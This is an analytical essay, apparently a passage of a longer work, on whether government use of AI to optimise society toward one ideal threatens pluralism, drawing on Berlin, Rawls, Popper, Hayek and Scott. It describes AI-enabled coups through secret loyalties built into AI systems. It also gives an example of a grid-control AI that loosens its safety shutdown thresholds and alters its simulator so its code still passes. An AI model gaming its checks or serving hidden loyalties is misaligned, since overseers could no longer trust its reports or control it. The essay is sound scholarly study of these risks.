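# Government use of AI to pursue one ideal of society, and whether it threatens pluralism

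## What pluralism is, and the argument that AI threatens it

Pluralism is a condition in which people can hold, live by and argue for different ideas of how to live. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far a government may go in favouring one such idea over the rest. AI gives this dispute new practical importance, because a government with capable AI might be able to promote a single ideal by watching, scoring, persuading and regulating a whole population.

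In a hypothetical case, a government gives an AI system the task of making its society "harmonious". Harmony has no standard measure, so a ministry defines it as fewer lawsuits, strikes, divorces and angry posts online. The system runs much of the state's everyday business. It controls which posts reach a large audience, how quickly permits are issued, and what the tutoring program in schools recommends when a pupil asks about a family quarrel. Over some years, the numbers of lawsuits, strikes, divorces and angry posts fall.

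A hypothetical citizen organises strikes and thinks that people in a good society argue openly about what they owe each other. Nobody arrests her, but her posts now reach forty people instead of four thousand, her union waits months for permission to march, and her daughter comes home from school convinced that complaining is a kind of illness. The mother has lost some of her power to live by her view and most of her power to argue for it, and her daughter may never hold it at all. The mother has also benefited, because her street is quieter and disputes that used to take years in court now end in an afternoon. Whether this exchange was good is a separate question from whether the ministry had the right to make it for her.

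The case is invented, but it assumes that AI spreads through public life, which is official policy in at least one large country. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), China's State Council called for faster adoption of AI across virtually every industry and segment of society between 2025 and 2035. Widespread adoption does not by itself determine which ideal, if any, the systems will serve.

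### Four things that share the name

Writers use "pluralism" to mean a claim about values, a fact about human judgement, variety in how people live, or a spread of power among institutions. They can easily defend one of these and believe they have defended another.

Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are many real goods, which conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. Its best-known defender was Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, who contrasted it with a belief he found in Plato, the Enlightenment and Marx. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, Berlin described that belief as holding that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin's own doubts about this belief began with Machiavelli, who admired the pagan virtues of republican Rome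 and saw that a state built on them had no room for Christian humility. Machiavelli thought that one had to choose between the pagan and Christian virtues, though he did not call the Christian ones false.

Berlin also argued that rigorous justice conflicts with mercy, and that total liberty for the strong ruins the weak. He called a perfect society in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". If he was right, better technology will not bring such a society closer, because these values would conflict whatever means were available.

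Berlin's remark in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) closely fits the ministry of harmony. When people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. If people disagree about ends, a machine can give an answer only after someone has made the disputed choice for it. Berlin thought that assuming all values lie on one scale treats a moral decision as something a slide rule could work out.

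Value pluralism does not require the ministry to stop, though. Berlin held that a people's liberty must be weighed against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order, and so cannot be unlimited. A value pluralist could judge that the harmonious society's gains in justice or peace outweigh the liberty lost, but on Berlin's account she would still have to count that liberty as a loss. If liberty is one good among several, a further argument is needed to show why it should usually take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin finds many ambiguities in his value pluralism, which other philosophers have been working on since.

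The American political philosopher John Rawls explained pluralism by how people judge, and took no position on the nature of values. Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, starts from citizens who hold comprehensive doctrines, his term for religions, philosophies and other broad outlooks on life. These citizens may be honest, well informed and ready to cooperate on fair terms, and still disagree. The evidence on hard questions is mixed, people who agree on what matters give it different weights, moral concepts have unclear boundaries, and people judge from different life experiences. Rawls called these obstacles the burdens of judgment, and the lasting disagreement they produce the fact of reasonable pluralism. In *Public Reason Revisited* he treated this disagreement as a basic feature of democracy.

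In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) wrote that a whole society could share one doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power. He applied this to a thoroughgoing liberal philosophy as much as to the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, his account of why people disagree has drawn extensive criticism, although almost everyone who works in this tradition assumes deep disagreement of a similar kind. Rawls's claim covers only reasonable people, who by his definition think it unreasonable to use political power to repress other reasonable doctrines, so it excludes a zealot who would gladly do so.

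Diversity of ways of life is a simpler matter because it concerns what people in a country do, which can be observed. It includes how they worship, marry, work, raise children and spend their evenings.

In the remaining sense, pluralism means that a country has many independent centres of power, such as courts, provinces, churches, newspapers and unions, that can refuse the government and survive. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, describes pluralist democracy as giving people with very different beliefs veto points over how the state governs them. His example is the United States, where Christians are a majority but the government cannot impose Christianity on everyone else. Berlin traced a related idea to the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who thought the main danger was how much authority any one person or group might hold. Constant pointed out that a man is no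 better off being crushed by a popular government than by a monarch.

These things do not always occur together. On an island of monks who have all chosen the same monastic rule, value pluralism is still true, since each monk gave up one real good, family life, for another, but there is almost no diversity of ways of life. Reasonable disagreement can also survive without diversity, as when a law makes everyone spend Sunday at the same church but people still disagree in earnest about God. Diversity can exist without independent power, as when an emperor lets Jews, Christians and Muslims keep their own schools and marriage customs but can end the arrangement at any time. And a federation may have independent courts, rival newspapers and provinces that resist the central government even though nearly everyone shares one faith and one idea of a decent life.

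The strike organiser was losing pluralism in the ordinary sense, which is the freedom to hold a view, live by it and argue for it. Diverse ways of life are a sign of this freedom, and it is safer where power is divided among many centres. Value pluralism and reasonable disagreement are reasons for wanting it.

None of the four amounts to relativism, the view that values are matters of taste or custom and that none is better than another. Berlin illustrated relativism with a preference for coffee over champagne, which leaves nothing to discuss. He thought values were objective, in that an outsider can see why someone would live for them even while rejecting them. He also thought their number was limited. He could not understand a man who worshipped wood simply because it was wood, and he allowed no compromise over slavery or ritual murder. Rawls's pluralism is also compatible with belief in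 truth, since a believer can hold that her religion is true and that it would be unreasonable to enforce it by law. Diversity and dispersed power are facts about a country, which people may welcome or regret whatever they believe about ethics. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar position on AI design: an organisation can accept that moral views differ radically and still base its systems on values that recur across cultures, such as safety, close relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life.

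### Social control and value-setting

The ministry did two jobs, value-setting and social control. Value-setting means deciding which values a society's rules, scores and AI systems will serve. The ministry did this when it decided that harmony, as measured by lawsuits and strikes, was what counted. Social control is how an authority gets people to conform, through means such as punishment, reward, surveillance and persuasion. Berlin used the phrase when describing a view shared by Hobbes and the liberals, that some part of human life must stay outside the sphere of social control.

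A government can control people without setting values, or do the reverse. An occupying army may control a town by strictly enforcing its existing laws without changing them. A parliament may set a value by proclaiming thrift the national virtue, yet control nobody because it passes no law, hires no inspectors and funds no campaign to promote it.

With AI, different people may also do the two jobs. A company can set the values of a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, as in a chatbot) long before any ministry buys it. The objections differ too. Someone who objects to cameras may not object to the goal they serve. But replacing the cameras with polite advice won't satisfy someone who objects to the goal itself. Rules on privacy and policing therefore address objections to the cameras but do little about objections to the goal.

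### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI in government hands threatens pluralism runs as follows.

1. CAPABILITY: AI lets a government steer conduct and belief across a whole society.
2. SPECIFICATION: Steering by AI requires a stated goal, which carries some values and omits others.
3. NARROWING: Pursuing that goal reduces the ways people can live and think.
4. PERSISTENCE: The reduction is hard to undo.
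5. STANDING: No government has the right to settle these questions for people who reasonably disagree.

The claim that there is a threat rests on CAPABILITY, SPECIFICATION and NARROWING together. PERSISTENCE affects how serious the threat is, and STANDING is the moral premise that makes it a wrong. The other four premises are mainly empirical but partly philosophical.

CAPABILITY is about the means AI provides, whatever the intentions of those who use them. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), states that wish to promote the "common good" could use the same methods as companies, such as personalised advertisements that guide people's habits in health or ecology, and AI moderators for public forums. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that AI also strengthens people who want to spread power more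 widely. How much AI helps a government bent on control is disputed. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) find inherent weaknesses in the technology, which many people regard as a silver bullet for authoritarians. If CAPABILITY fails, and AI adds little to what police, schools and newspapers could already do, then AI poses no new threat and the older debates about state power are enough. An attempt to impose one ideal could still hurt people. In the address in The New York Review of Books, Berlin compared such attempts to breaking more and more eggs for an omelette that never appears.

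An optimising system needs an objective, the quantity that its builders design it to raise. The premise SPECIFICATION concerns this objective. The ministry had to reduce harmony to a few counts, which did not show that a strike had put right a grievance or that a marriage should have ended. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) presents a dilemma for anyone who hopes to avoid choosing an objective: a system that enforces one universal ethical standard will clash with legitimate moral traditions, and a system that tries to accommodate every tradition will run into contradictions that no algorithm can resolve. The premise is partly conceptual, because it depends on what optimising means, and partly empirical, because a government might use AI without optimising anything across society. For example, it might give each citizen an assistant that serves only that citizen's ends. The argument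 would not apply to such a state, because its AI, however powerful, would pursue no single ideal.

A government can pursue a stated goal without doing harm. A campaign against cholera, for example, makes people healthier without making them less varied. So the argument also needs NARROWING. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists "belief homogenization" and "normative centralization" among seven threats to a society's ability to work out its collective interests and act on them. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts that dissent and self-reinvention will become rarer as fear of being watched spreads. Measuring NARROWING requires someone to decide which differences count, because a country that gains thirty diets has not made up for losing three religions.

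If NARROWING fails because the goal allows or even protects many ways of life, a government could push hard toward it without threatening pluralism. *Positive Alignment* proposes systems that can represent several conceptions of the good (views of what makes a life or a society go well) and reason about the trade-offs among them, though a citizen might still ask who chose that design.

Voters can reverse most bad policies once they notice them, but the case for PERSISTENCE starts from the possibility that they might not notice. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), however, a loss of control over culture is hidden from them, because culture shapes what they want. The strike organiser's daughter, for example, will not miss a view she never held. Politics may also make reversal harder. Nepali Times' *Can democracy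 survive AI* raises the possibility that AI will make closed political systems more stable than open ones. The extreme case is lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. If PERSISTENCE fails, the loss is still real, and some people will spend their working lives under it, but a later government can repair it, so it belongs with other serious policy mistakes.

STANDING draws mostly on Rawls. In *Justice as Fairness*, he argued that political power is always coercive and that in a constitutional regime it belongs to all citizens as equals. He concluded that it is unreasonable for some citizens to use that power to impose their own doctrine on constitutional questions where reasonable people are bound to differ, even if the doctrine is true. Defenders of state neutrality go further and say that a state should not justify its laws by claiming that one conception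 of the good is superior. Perfectionists answer that a state may promote some ways of living because they are better.

If the perfectionists are right and STANDING is false, a shrinking range of lives is not in itself an objection, and much depends on whether the ministry's harmony is worth having. It is also possible that STANDING is true and CAPABILITY is false. The ministry's system would then change nobody's life, but the strike organiser could still complain that the ministry had claimed authority over her that it did not have.

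## What has limited rulers who wanted to remake society, and what AI changes

Rulers tried to steer whole societies long before computers existed, and some of their most ambitious plans ended in famine or collapse. Judging the premise CAPABILITY, that AI lets a government steer conduct and belief across a society, requires knowing what stopped those rulers and whether AI overcomes it.

### Why planned societies have failed

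The philosopher Karl Popper compared two kinds of reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian reformer starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to fit it. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution to deal with an urgent evil, such as unemployment, and looks at the result before going further. Popper preferred piecemeal reform largely because people can learn from it. If a government changes farming, schooling and marriage law in the same year and the harvest fails, nobody can tell which change was to blame. Rebuilding a society also makes many people's lives worse for years, so the rulers expect complaints and get used to ignoring them, including the ones that would have shown them the plan was failing. Popper thought even a well-meaning dictator would have this trouble.

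In the same year, the economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay on why central planning of an economy goes wrong. Hayek argued that an economy depends largely on local, short-lived knowledge. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers, and whose knowledge never reaches a statistical office. Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers worldwide use less of it, though few of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

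The political scientist James C. Scott studied state schemes that ended in disaster, among them Soviet collective farming and the villages into which Tanzania forced its peasants in the 1970s. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that the worst disasters need four conditions together:

- The state has made society legible, which means that it has reduced people and land to standard categories that officials can count.
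- Its leaders believe in high modernism, Scott's name for an excessive confidence that experts can redesign life on scientific lines.
- The government is willing and able to use force.
- Civil society, meaning unions, churches and other independent groups, is too weak to resist.

Scott opens with the German foresters who, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because uniform trees were easy to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the variety of life that kept the soil fertile.

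AI greatly strengthens the first of Scott's conditions, since it can count and sort things that land registers never recorded. It may also make leaders more confident. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes digital authoritarianism as Scott's high-modernist dream with continual measurement and automated intervention added. But adopting AI does not by itself remove a country's free courts or strong unions, so on Scott's account the danger is greatest where civil society was already weak.

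These writers mostly describe rulers who know too little, partly because frightened subjects hide the truth. Rulers also need officials and soldiers, who may refuse orders. AI affects each of these limits differently.

### Knowledge scattered among many people

Planning a whole society depends on a chain of steps. For example, someone notices that a well is dry, and a clerk fits this into a category on a form. An office in the capital combines the form with thousands of others, makes a decision and sends back an order. Each step used to take time and lose detail, and AI can shorten all of them. Meters, cameras and payment records supply facts without a clerk. A language model can read a villager's letter in her own words, and one system can work out a different order for every village.

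The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1967 that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. On Hayek's account, the real difficulty was that nobody had the numbers to put into the equations. AI weakens this objection because it can collect or estimate many of those numbers. It can also learn, from recordings of people at work, some skills that they cannot put into words.

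Some knowledge, though, does not exist until people act. A baker finds out whether customers want a new bread by baking it, and Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts. The same holds for ways of living. A couple who join a commune learn whether the life suits them by living it, and a complete record of how everyone lived last year would not contain the answer. A government could use AI to learn from thousands of such trials only if it let people make them.

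A government could also reduce its ignorance by making people more alike, and so easier to know. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that a planner who cannot learn what so many people think will try to make their interests and beliefs uniform through education and propaganda. The foresters had done something similar when they planted one species. A tutoring program that every pupil used would make this easier than it was in Popper's day. The planner's ignorance has protected pluralism by making plans fail, but it also gives the planner a reason to reduce the differences between people.

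### Officials and soldiers who may refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, which spreads some power through a society, and that AI could end this dependence by doing their work. The paper describes several routes to a coup. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later trusts. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

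A ruler who wants to remake a society needs teachers, judges, clerks and police officers to cooperate for decades, while a coup needs cooperation for only a few days. The ruler therefore has even more to gain than a coup plotter from replacing them with AI. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes a similar argument about repression: autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, many people will go only so far, and AI would have no such limit.

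Surveillance has required a great deal of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million people. AI can now do much of the listening and reading that these people did. It can also replace police who would stop travellers at a railway station. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts that during a 2022 banking scandal in China's Henan province, local officials reportedly kept depositors from travelling to a protest by remotely turning their Covid health codes red.

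People usually refuse orders quietly. A teacher skips a chapter, or a clerk approves a form that he should have sent back. Scott pointed out that official plans depend on such departures from the rules. He wrote that Paris taxi drivers protested by obeying the traffic code to the letter, which brought the city's traffic to a stop. An AI system in the clerk's place would apply the ministry's rule every time unless somebody told it otherwise. The strike organiser in the ministry of harmony example would lose the help of a sympathetic clerk who might have hurried her permit along, but she would also be safe from a clerk who hated unions.

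So far, AI has reduced rulers' dependence on other people less than these arguments might suggest. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that AI tools on Chinese platforms screen posts first, but human reviewers still decide the doubtful cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. He says it is unclear whether AI has reduced such costs. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but protesters still filled the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime still needed people willing to shoot, since *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes its survival to live ammunition and foreign militias.

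Even a government with robot soldiers would need people to run its power stations, repair its machines and write its systems' instructions. But it would need far fewer people than an army and a civil service employ, so a ruler could more easily watch them or pay them well. Of the three limits, AI could weaken this one most if machines come to do physical work as well as office work.

### Subjects who hide what they think

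The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes two conflicting aims of authoritarian governments. They censor unhappy people to stop them from organising, but they also want to know how unhappy people are, so that a small protest does not grow into a revolution before anyone in the capital notices, as happened in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Censorship makes the second aim harder because people stop saying what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly claiming to want something other than what one privately wants. It helps explain why some of these governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

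In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that gathering all information in one place had hurt the dictatorships of the twentieth century, but that with machine learning it might give dictatorships an advantage over democracies.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) takes the opposite view. In Farrell's summary, officials whose careers depend on a statistic will falsify it, and a system that learns from false figures will produce false conclusions. Democracies have biased systems too, but people harmed by them can complain in public and sometimes get the systems corrected. Where complaint is dangerous, an error can reinforce itself. Suppose a system wrongly marks a district as disloyal. The police make more arrests there, the arrests enter the records, and the next version of the system learns from records that appear to confirm the mistake.

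Farrell concedes that the article offered plausible claims more than proof, but the political scientist Eddie Yang ran a test. More repression leaves less useful information in the data, so AI that learns from the data performs worse. Yang called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). By Farrell's account, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, then simulated ways of improving a censorship model. Adding more posts from the censored network barely helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, beyond the censors' reach, improved accuracy significantly.

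Law doubts that imported data can close the gap, because people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear abroad. As an example of what machines miss, he cites the 2022 protest in which people held up blank sheets of paper. But Yang's test covered only one task, recognising posts that a censor would want to remove. It did not measure how well a government can find out what its people want or change their minds.

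Even with more honest data, a system that looks for rare threats could flag far more innocent people than real threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives the example of a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat. Setting a stricter threshold for flagging people would spare more of the innocent but miss more of the threats. This is a serious problem for a secret police force, which must question or arrest the people it flags. It matters much less to the ministry of harmony, which only shows a post to fewer readers. If the ministry wrongly buries a harmless post, the author may never find out, and the ministry loses almost nothing.

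The main reply to Farrell and Yang is that better sensors and models reduce a government's need for honest reports. It can measure a harvest by satellite without asking a farmer or a party secretary, and use electricity meters to check whether a factory is running. A language model trained on text from around the world has already learned from uncensored political argument, the kind of material that helped in Yang's test. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never post. Yang accepts in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI, but maintains in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data will not be enough.

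The reply is strong on physical facts. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Satellites would have exposed the false figures, but they might not have saved the peasants, because Mao Zedong had other warnings. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao removed him from his post. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model of how rulers come to act this way. In this model, repression makes a dictator safer today but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. AI could give such a ruler accurate advice, but it would help only if he wanted accurate advice.

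AI surveillance is better at tracking what people do than at revealing what they think. A family that attends every parade looks the same on camera whether it is devoted or afraid. Private conversations reveal more, but they become less revealing once people learn that the government reads them too.

Governments have stayed in power despite poor information. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, including through the famine. A government that misreads its people is less likely to create the society it wants, but it can still close churches and newspapers while it tries. The information problem is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will let rulers reach their ideal, but a much weaker reason to doubt that their attempts will damage pluralism.

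### The Emirati plan to write laws with AI

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI in lawmaking. The cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to link them with court rulings, official procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the system would track every day how new laws affected the public and the economy and would continually propose amendments, according to Economy Middle East's *UAE Cabinet establishes AI Legislative Intelligence Office*. It would also draft new laws, according to The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*, which cited the Financial Times. The state news agency, in text carried in The Tribune's *UAE Cabinet approves launch of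 first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem*, promised that lawmaking would be up to 70 per cent faster and would preserve the country's "societal values".

A white paper followed in January 2026, written by the cabinet's secretariat with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* describes the white paper's central idea as a "digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of the country's whole body of law. The AI would look for gaps and contradictions, draft legislation within limits that people set, and measure each new law against defined metrics. The white paper ranks clear, coherent law above faster lawmaking.

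In late 2026 the system was still under development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported on 20 November a speech by the cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, who said that the government aimed to open the system to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Specialists would review the AI's drafts. The article names no law that the system had drafted. A federal decree-law issued in December lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions, but it requires human oversight and bars AI from exercising the bodies' discretionary powers (Al Amir, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*).

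So far, the case shows what one government intends to do with AI, but not yet that AI can remake a society. The design looks more like Popper's piecemeal reform than a utopian blueprint, since officials would change a law, watch the effects and correct it. But Popper's method relies on people being free to say that a reform has hurt them. Emirati law punishes online posts that damage the state's reputation, and the country's half-elected federal council only advises on legislation. The system could quickly detect that a new rule had reduced the time it takes to open a shop, but would have much more trouble detecting that people thought the rule unjust.

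## What happens when a society is optimised toward one goal

The Emirati white paper proposes using AI to measure each new law against defined metrics, which someone has to choose. If SPECIFICATION is right, choosing them already favours some values over others. Whether it also leaves people fewer ways to live, as NARROWING claims, depends on what the metrics reward.

### Choosing what to count

An objective can be as narrow as the number of days without a strike. A government that wants its objective to stand for everyone's good needs what economists call a social welfare function, a formula that turns the situations of all members of a society into one number. A common form is

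W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ measures how well person i's life is going, wᵢ is the weight that person i receives, and Σ means adding up the results for everyone. A policy with a higher W counts as better. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that such formulas appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a number of this kind.

Somebody has to decide how much weight each person's well-being gets. Suppose one policy would leave three neighbours with 9, 9 and 2 points of well-being, and another would leave them with 6 each. A utilitarian planner, who gives everyone equal weight, prefers the first policy because its total is 20 points rather than 18. A planner who judges a society by its worst-off member, a rule that economists name after Rawls, prefers the second because the worst-off neighbour has 6 points rather than 2. The two planners can agree on every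 fact about the neighbours and still disagree about which policy to choose.

Choosing the measure u is a similar decision. If u is the amount a person consumes and everyone has equal weight, W is total consumption, and a system that maximises it will ignore who gets what. If u is reported satisfaction, people who have learned to expect little will score well. If u is physical health, a monk's fasting counts as a policy failure. Officials cannot avoid the choice by collecting everyone's rankings of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can always combine those rankings into one consistent ranking.

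SPECIFICATION is therefore well supported whenever a government optimises across a whole society, but that alone is a weak objection to using AI. A finance minister who builds a hospital instead of a railway also puts some people's interests ahead of others', usually without writing down how much weight each gets. A written formula at least gives citizens something specific to dispute.

### One hundred families

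Suppose a country has 100 families, of which 60 prefer to farm, 25 to fish and 15 to herd. Each family gets 10 points of satisfaction from its preferred way of life and 4 from either of the others. The state has an index of the good society, which gives 10 points for each family that farms, 7 for each that fishes and 4 for each that herds.

If the families choose for themselves, each gets 10 points of satisfaction, for a total of 1,000. The index stands at 60 × 10 + 25 × 7 + 15 × 4 = 835. A system that maximises the index will move every family to farming. Officials who look only at the index will then see it rise by almost 20 per cent, to 1,000, even though total satisfaction has fallen to 60 × 10 + 40 × 4 = 760.

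Now suppose the system can also change tastes, through schools, entertainment and patient advice, until all 100 families love farming. Satisfaction returns to 1,000.

| | State index | Total satisfaction | Ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families choose | 835 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Everyone moves to farming | 1,000 | 760 | 1 |
| Everyone farms and loves it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Diversity has gone, and neither the index nor the satisfaction total measures the loss. People could dispute how bad the loss is, since no family is unhappy any more, and parents, preachers and advertisers change people's tastes all the time. But the fishing and herding families would have objected to the programme beforehand, and the programme produced their later approval. Their children can no longer learn to fish or herd from people who know how. The country has also lost a safeguard, because if a blight destroys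 the crops, nobody will remember another way to live.

A defender of state direction could reply that the example leaves out the benefits of living alike. Suppose families who all farm can share machines and schools, and each gains 3 points as a result. Even if no one's tastes change, total satisfaction under universal farming is then 1,060, which is more than under free choice, so a utilitarian planner would approve. But the 40 families who wanted to fish or herd would have 7 points each instead of 10, so the case for moving them depends on letting other people's gains outweigh their losses.

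Officials might also try to account for both numbers by adding them together. Moving a fishing family to farming raises the index by 3 and lowers satisfaction by 6, while moving a herding family raises the index by 6 and lowers satisfaction by 6. If an index point counts for one and a half times as much as a satisfaction point, the system will move all the herders, because the officials rated their way of life lowest, and leave the fishing families alone. If it counts for more than twice as much, the system will move everyone.

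Specifying a goal does not by itself narrow the range of ways people live. If the system had maximised satisfaction, with fixed tastes and no gains from living alike, it would have left every family where it was. The range narrowed because the state ranked some ways of life above others, and the power to change tastes then removed the fall in satisfaction that might have warned officials.

### Goods that an objective leaves out

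The state in the example deliberately ranked herding low, but a government can also do damage by forgetting something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the world can hold only so much of everything at once. She gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these features. The machine then changes the world step by step until it can't raise the objective any further.

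Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose a missing feature were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly, freeing room under the limit to raise a feature that the objective includes. That would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

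Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no amount can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement alone will end with about 7 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the two features left out can fall below zero, and people gain at first but eventually end up worse off than they started, whichever two features the designers choose to maximise.

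Losing a feature that was left out of the goal may do little harm if the feature hardly mattered. Under the second theorem, the harm has no limit when two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough.

If a government resembled this machine, the theorems would strongly support NARROWING. The strike organiser's marches take up streets, police time and public attention that the ministry of harmony could use for its own goal, and its objective gives them no value. But the model assumes that reducing something the objective leaves out always frees something useful for the goal, and in real societies many goods support each other. A government that wanted only growth would have a reason to tolerate newspapers that expose corruption, to the extent that they helped growth. The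 model also assumes that the machine keeps optimising to the limit and that its objective never changes, but most ministries run out of money, staff or patience long before that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is for the machine to hold constant every feature its objective leaves out, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange, because nobody has a full list of the features to protect. The other is to keep changing the objective to cover whatever people care about most at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires that people be free to complain, as Popper's piecemeal reform does.

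An objective can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable end only rarely, because each visit requires it to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also rewards a means to that end, even at one-twentieth of the value, the system stays at the means permanently, because small, steady rewards add up to more than a large, rare one. The ministry of harmony took a similar risk when it counted lawsuits. Having few lawsuits may help people live well together, but a system that earns credit for it every day has little reason to attempt anything slower.

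Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective needs before a very capable system can safely pursue it. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes and never the actions that lead to them. Under their assumptions, the information needed is at least

D / p

where D grows with the number of bits it takes to identify one acceptable outcome, and p is the best chance that a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome. Dividing by p matters because the first acceptable outcome on a list will probably be out of reach, so the objective must cover a great many alternatives. If D were 1,000 bits and p were one in a million, the designers would have to supply at least a billion bits.

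Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of an AI that runs an electricity grid and whose goal is to reduce outages and pass safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

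The basic theorem assumes that knowing how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about similar ones, which is plainly too pessimistic. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays enormous if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A system that understood people well might still generalise better than this grouping assumes. They also use "catastrophe" to mean something much worse than a country in which everyone farms.

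They also prove that a system with a poor objective can do better than no optimisation at all, provided its capability is limited in the right way. Crude targets such as school attendance or tonnes of grain may therefore have done some good partly because governments pursued them weakly. If governments use AI to pursue the same targets more strongly, those targets become more dangerous.

### Two early experiments with AI as a planner

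*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tests an AI planner that sets taxes, built by researchers from Harvard University and the software company Salesforce. In the simulated world where it operates, four or ten workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that raise its score. A worker's score rises with income after tax and falls with labour.

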